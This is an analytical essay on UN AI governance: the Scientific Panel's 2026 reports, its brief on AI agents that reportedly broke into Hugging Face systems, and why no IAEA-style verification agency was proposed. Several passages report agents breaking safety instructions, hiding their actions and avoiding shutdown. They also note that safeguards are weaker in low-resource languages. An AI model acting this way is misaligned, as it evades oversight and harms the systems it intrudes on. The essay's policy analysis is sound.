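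The objection is much stronger for claims about the future. The members listed "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and an "exponential acceleration of the technology" as long-term developments, without giving dates, probabilities or sources. They also wrote, again without a source, that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act. This is plausible, but a reader can't tell whether it comes from a study or from the members' own judgement. The IPCC addresses this problem by attaching standard terms for confidence and likelihood to its findings. The Panel has no such scale, but could adopt one without any new powers.

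A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai valued the report for how quickly experts from different countries and disciplines had largely agreed on core issues. That agreement is politically encouraging, given who was on the Panel, but it does not answer the US government, because forty people can agree on the basis of a shared intuition.

Many of the sources are preprints that no journal has reviewed, and for the case study on hacking the members relied heavily on what Anthropic had published about its own Mythos model. The Panel avoided the delay of peer review, but the only company information it got was already public.

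There are signs of haste too. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives the starting year as 1940 and limits the claim to the United States. The members also wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", citing the UN's trade and development agency. That number probably comes from the Advisory Body's 2024 count of countries that had joined none of seven initiatives, which was also 118. If so, it measures who signed up to those initiatives rather than who takes part in discussions.

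### The briefs on AI agents and capacity-building

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). On 21 September, the Panel published its first thematic brief, on what the incident meant for human control of AI.

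The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave its main conclusions in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The Panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Researchers had long warned that this would require a system with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". People stopped the incident, but the Panel's members did not think this gave any assurance about more capable agents.

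The members offered two explanations, which call for different remedies. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, which better security practice would fix. The more worrying one is that the way developers train agents today can give them goals of their own, so that they deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If so, safeguards that work today might fail against agents that can understand and plan around them. The members saw incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as a starting point, but doubted that these would be enough.

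The brief answers the American objection better than the July report did. In July, the Panel's evidence that AI systems break safety instructions to avoid being shut down came from laboratory settings. By September, the Panel had a real case to examine, and it distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen later. It did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as reassuring. It also published within a few months of the events, which the IPCC's procedures would not allow.

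On the other hand, one incident is a narrow basis for the press release's statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Oweke had noted in June that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and this one came out as an unedited advance version. The members also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. At the UN, that phrase usually refers to states acting together against threats to peace, which is close to the limit of what a non-military mandate covers.

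A second brief, on capacity-building, followed in November. Its summary in the UN Innovation Network's library, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, dated 20 November, is much calmer. The Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and that applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. It also found that people can get round safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. It recommended no single path, which fits the instruction to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

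### Independence and its price

Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, and so knows how the Panel was designed. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any way for governments to influence the Panel, and the resolution left the matter vague. It also does not specify how the Panel should choose evidence, review drafts or settle disputes, so the co-chairs and vice-chairs must both work out the rules and apply them.

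Oweke warned that too much government involvement would damage the Panel's scientific credibility, but that an isolated panel might produce findings that policymakers ignore. Ties to industry also threaten the Panel's independence, since four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies.

According to Oweke, member states were also unwilling to put the UN's digital technology office in charge of support and wanted to draw on a wider group of agencies. The Panel's secretariat has staff from several agencies, but its coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, heads the digital technology office and sat on the Advisory Body. The Panel's September press release addresses part of this concern by stating that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN review or approval. The drafting staff also answer to the Panel on substance.

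That protects the Panel from the UN but does not improve its standing with governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise during the negotiations, in which an advisory council would approve the final report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. States were probably right not to adopt it, because a yearly report leaves little time for a round of political review and a formal vote would encourage governments to take sides on the science. The drawback is that governments can now ignore the Panel without contradicting anything they have approved.

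Others doubt that the Panel can be as neutral as it claims. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration* argued that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already political, and that the Panel shares the UN's habit of treating AI adoption as a condition of development. There is some support for this in the July text, where the Panel's members went beyond scientific findings by calling a UN-based platform a "promising option" for continuous dialogue and writing that Guterres's proposed fund for AI "may help".

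Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the Panel's definition of AI, which describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning objectives or anyone who designs them. In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped those words in 2023. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, still describes a system that is "designed to operate" with some degree of autonomy. Salvaggio thought the Panel's wording would lead policymakers to overlook the designers' role, since people who concentrate on what a system can do tend to forget who built it that way. Salvaggio also linked the wording to Bengio's warnings about existential risk, and considered those warnings free advertising for the industry.

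The criticism of the definition is fair, but the claim that the Panel erases human responsibility is overstated. Salvaggio acknowledged one passage that blames design and deployment decisions for harm, but there are several more. The members wrote that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

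Taking loss of control seriously does not excuse the companies either. In the September brief, the members attributed the problem to neglected security and to training methods, both of which are human choices. The OECD's older wording also has a problem here, because it is based on human-defined objectives and does not cover a system that adopts a goal nobody gave it. The Panel could keep its broad definition and add that people design, train and deploy these systems.

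## Which functions did the final report keep, and why did it not propose an agency like the IAEA?

The Scientific Panel can warn governments about a risk, but it cannot inspect a company or order it to stop. The IAEA is the usual model for that kind of work. In its final report, the Advisory Body considered such an agency for AI but decided not to recommend one for the time being. Its members explained how AI differs from nuclear technology, but governments' reluctance probably mattered more.

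### How the IAEA works

Countries without nuclear weapons get help from the IAEA with nuclear energy, medicine and agriculture, and in return they let the agency check that they are not building a bomb. Governments founded the agency in 1957, but most of its inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

The checking is mostly accountancy. A state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors compare the records with what they find on site, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They want to notice quickly if a "significant quantity" goes missing. That is roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

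This method catches a state that diverts declared material, but not one that hides a whole programme, as inspectors discovered in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Most states have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

The IAEA cannot punish a state that breaks its obligations. Its board of 35 countries can report the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

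The treaty recognises the same five countries as nuclear-weapon states, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites that they choose to offer. An AI agency could not work like this, because most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is in the United States and China. An agency that inspected only other countries would miss most of it.

### Who wanted an IAEA for AI?

The best-known proposal for such an agency came from OpenAI, one of the companies it would have inspected. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than any that existed. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety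 standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it law.

The three founders wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk and to let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. They also wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold, and they placed the systems of 2023 below it. The proposal would therefore have placed no burden on OpenAI at the time, though it would have greatly restricted the company's later work.

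Three weeks later, at a press conference on 12 June 2023, Guterres said he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to China Daily (2023). In his July speech to the Security Council, he was less specific about the model but still wanted a UN entity to "establish and administer" agreed mechanisms for monitoring AI. Fifteen months after the press conference, his advisers declined to recommend such an agency, and he gave their proposals his full support, as ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* reported.

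### The case for the model, and its limits

The argument for copying the IAEA is that inspections could give rivals a reason to trust each other. If two countries both fear a dangerous AI system but each suspects the other of building one, neither will slow down because of a promise alone. The IAEA's bargain also has an obvious equivalent in AI, since poorer countries want access to models and computing power (function 5 in the 2023 list) and could accept safety rules (function 7) in exchange.

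The UN AI Advisory Body acknowledged the parallel between AI and nuclear energy but thought it was limited in several ways. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of what a weapons programme needs. "AI", by contrast, is a loose term for a technology with a very wide range of uses, and companies hold many of the most powerful systems. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, but the members expected weaponised AI to be neither.

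The members found the other candidates imperfect too. Civil aviation and shipping have agencies that set safety rules, but separating civilian from military uses of a general-purpose model is much harder than telling an airliner from a fighter jet. Those industries also already had national regulators to apply the rules. The members thought CERN was a better precedent than the IAEA for sharing benefits, because an early plan to pool nuclear fuel had not worked as intended.

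Most of this is right, but the point about cost and concealment applies more to using a model than to building one. The members noted in a footnote that a given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced systems get more expensive, and that the advanced ones are arguably the most important to control. Training such a system takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide. The analogy therefore fits best for the handful of projects that OpenAI's founders had in mind, and least for a criminal with a downloaded model.

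### Could chips play the part of nuclear material?

OpenAI's founders suggested that tracking computing power and energy use might make an agency workable. Advanced AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count them, and a data centre holding many thousands of them needs a power supply that is hard to disguise.

Counting a country's chips would show how much computing it could do, but not what the chips were used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the records could account for the snapshots. Monitoring the chip supply chain would make it hard to collect a large stock in secret. The scheme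 closely resembles nuclear accountancy, which also checks a declaration against a physical trace.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) described a wider set of methods in six largely independent layers, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programmes. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. But they warned that nobody had yet built or properly tested many of these technologies.

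Even if the technology works, chips differ from plutonium in three ways that matter for an agency:

- **Purpose:** a bomb's worth of plutonium is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, while the same chips can train a weather model or a hacking agent. Inspectors need to know about the work as well as the hardware, and companies and armed forces both want to keep that secret.
- **Thresholds:** the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, if at all. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so an agency would have to keep lowering its limit and inspecting more sites.
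- **Copies:** once a developer has trained a model, it is a file. Guterres's remark that AI tools leave very little trace when they move applies to this file, though not to the data centre that produced it.

Chips could therefore support an agreement about how developers train the largest models. They would be much less useful against the misuse of models already in circulation, which was a large part of the Advisory Body's concern under function 6.

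### What the consultations said

After the interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 expert discussions with over 500 participants. Its members wrote that this feedback largely confirmed the need for the seven functions, except for the harder ones. For those, respondents wanted treaty obligations first and saw no case yet for enforcement in governing "AI as a technology". That wording does not rule out enforcement against particular uses of AI.

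Later in the final report, the members added a more political reason. They found that member states had little interest in "an expensive new organization". Some respondents instead wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth" that would do more than coordinate. The members did not say how many people held each view, so readers cannot tell whether the case against an agency prevailed because more people supported it or because governments were making it.

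The IAEA's history does not quite support the demand for a treaty first. States did need a treaty to found the agency, but it inspected individual facilities under narrower agreements for years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a general mandate. By 1970, governments could give the job to an organisation with trained staff and tested methods. If AI verification takes years to develop, as Baker and colleagues' list of untested technologies suggests, waiting for a treaty before starting would leave its signatories with no way to check on each other.

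The US government objected more broadly, preferring existing UN agencies to new ones for AI in general. This preference does not help much with verification, because no existing UN agency has the expertise or authority to inspect an AI data centre. An American official could reply without contradiction that nobody should have that authority. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

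Better verification technology would answer doubts about whether an agency is feasible, but it would not persuade a government that objects to international inspectors in principle. An agency could also achieve very little without American consent, because so much of the world's computing power is in the United States.

### Where the seven functions went

The UN AI Advisory Body ended up with seven recommendations, but they do not correspond one to one with the seven functions.

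| Function in 2023 | Nearest recommendation in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment | International scientific panel | Kept, without the rating of individual models |
| 2. Interoperability | Policy dialogue twice a year | Weakened: states would share good practice, not endorse a global framework |
| 3. Standards | AI standards exchange | Weakened: a register and a forum for debate |
| 4. Enabling use | Capacity development network | Partly kept: training stays, but common liability rules do not |
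| 5. Shared resources | Global fund for AI and capacity development network | Kept, with more detail |
| 6. Monitoring and emergencies | Voluntary sharing of incidents at the policy dialogue | Weakened; emergency response deferred |
| 7. Compliance | None | Deferred to a possible future agency |
| – | Global AI data framework | Added |
| – | AI office in the UN Secretariat | Added |

The final report's choices follow the hardness scale fairly well. It kept the softest function almost intact and left the hardest out of its recommendations. Function 5 is the main exception, and it was also an exception on the scale itself.

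The final report weakened incident reporting more than any other function. Under its proposal, states would voluntarily share significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" the ability of their own agencies to respond. This leaves out near misses and anything a government managed to contain, though others could often learn from these cases. States would also share incidents at meetings held every six months, which is far too slow for an emergency. In the earlier example of an attack on waterworks, country D needed a warning within hours but could have learned what went wrong only afterward.

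The members said they did not want the UN to add to the growing number of AI standards. They had counted 117 from the main international bodies by mid-2024, with no agreed definitions of terms such as fairness, safety or transparency. The exchange would keep a register of standards, compare definitions and look for gaps. The members left open the possibility of the harder functions, noting that an agency could one day verify compliance with formal safety standards if these were developed.

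The members proposed the data framework in response to complaints that the interim report had said too little about training data. It would produce model contracts, common standards for recording where data come from, and data trusts, in which trustees control access on terms the owners set. It would not create new rights over data. The members suggested that the UN's trade law commission could start the process.

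The members thought it unrealistic for the fund to promise computing power that even rich countries and companies struggle to buy. It would instead provide a minimum: shared machines for training small and medium-sized models, datasets that no company has a commercial reason to build, and places to test systems. They took the idea for the network of training centres from CERN, but imagined a "distributed" version spread across regions.

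The AI office would coordinate this work with a small staff, many of them on loan from other parts of the UN. The members explained this choice by saying they had considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. That criterion explains the table better than the nuclear analogy does. The UN could easily set up a dialogue or an office within a year, but not a verification system, even if the world badly needed one.

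### When would the Advisory Body reconsider?

The members did not rule out an agency for good. They wrote that states might need one with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They gave three possible triggers:

1. the prospect that somebody will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
2. the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
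3. signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024

An agency could then set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten peace or cause grave breaches of human rights, investigate incidents, verify that states meet their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and remedies, and promote peaceful uses. The final report therefore kept roughly functions 3, 5, 6 and 7 as a contingency plan, combined in a single organisation.

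The plan is weak because nobody has the job of announcing that a trigger has been reached. The members suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on the question and that the policy dialogue could discuss incidents, but member states would decide whether to start negotiations. The triggers are also vague. The first mentions only a "prospect", and the Scientific Panel's 2026 findings about loss of control come close to meeting that standard.

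The UN AI Advisory Body itself warned that, given AI's speed and opacity, a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. In the historical example it gave, limits on chemical weapons began with the Hague Convention of 1899, but states did not conclude a convention with a full system of inspections until 1993.

### The Global Dialogue

The policy dialogue is the second recommendation the UN has clearly carried out, after the Scientific Panel. The General Assembly created both with the same resolution in August 2025. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. States chose to meet once a year, although the Advisory Body wanted meetings twice a year.

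EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reported that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the Geneva dialogue. *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网, reported about 1,500 delegates, so the two may have counted different groups. Either way, the meeting did well on inclusion, the gap the Advisory Body had illustrated by noting that 118 countries were outside every major initiative.

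The meeting's four priorities were AI's opportunities and effects, capacity-building and the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. They did not include sharing information about incidents.

It is less clear what the meeting achieved. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially the safety of children. Participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures. The headline attributes the call to the whole conference, but the article describes speeches and appeals, not commitments.

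A comparison of the written statements on EJIL: Talk!, a blog on international law, found little common ground on principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Japan nor Türkiye referred to human rights. This is hard to reconcile with the Advisory Body's finding in 2024 that its principle on human rights and international law had the strongest support of the five. The omissions suggest that many governments have other priorities, although leaving a subject out of a short statement does not prove opposition to it.

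Many states called for some coordination on security, but they said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace. They repeatedly raised access to the technology, and the EJIL: Talk! contributors thought this was the area where the Dialogue could produce commitments. If the contributors are right, the UN will make progress on sharing benefits, which is the first half of the IAEA's bargain, but will get no safeguards in return.

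### Measured against the 2023 timetable

Counted from publication, the longest period with an end date in the interim report's table, 36 months, runs out on 21 December 2026.

| Time allowed | Due by | Tasks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–12 months | December 2024 | Assessment, horizon scanning, risk classification, participation, policy meetings, coordination | First Panel report and first Dialogue in July 2026; the Panel does not rate models |
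| 12–24 months | December 2025 | Access to benefits, capacity building, joint research, harmonisation, standards | Mixed: the fund was still a proposal in July 2026 |
| 24–36 months | December 2026 | Negotiating norms | Non-binding UN texts since March 2024 |
| Over 36 months | No date | Enforcement, emergency response, monitoring and verification | Not yet due |

The Panel's first report and the Dialogue, which the members had expected to be quick tasks, both came about a year and a half late, although neither requires a government to change its laws. Most of the delay came before either body existed, because states took nearly a year after adopting the Global Digital Compact to agree on terms for them.

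The advisory body had put norms near the end of its timetable, presumably because its members were thinking of global treaties. Non-binding norms, at least, came earlier. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without opposition in March 2024, three months after the interim report, and the Council of Europe adopted a binding convention in May. The non-binding resolution was quicker to agree than a panel, which needs members, staff and a budget.

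In the second group, states mostly passed the work to existing bodies. The Compact gave data governance to a working group under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, with a remit wider than AI training data. It also encouraged established standards organisations to work together. States did not create the central AI office that the Advisory Body wanted, and left existing UN staff to support the Panel. This reliance on existing bodies is close to what the US government had recommended in 2024, although the Panel and the Dialogue are new.

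The members set no deadline for the three hardest tasks, so these cannot be overdue. But the interim report implied that work on them would be under way by the end of 2026, and the final report removed them from the programme. Preparing for verification would include testing the methods on real data centres and agreeing what inspectors may see. Governments could begin both before settling on a treaty or an agency.
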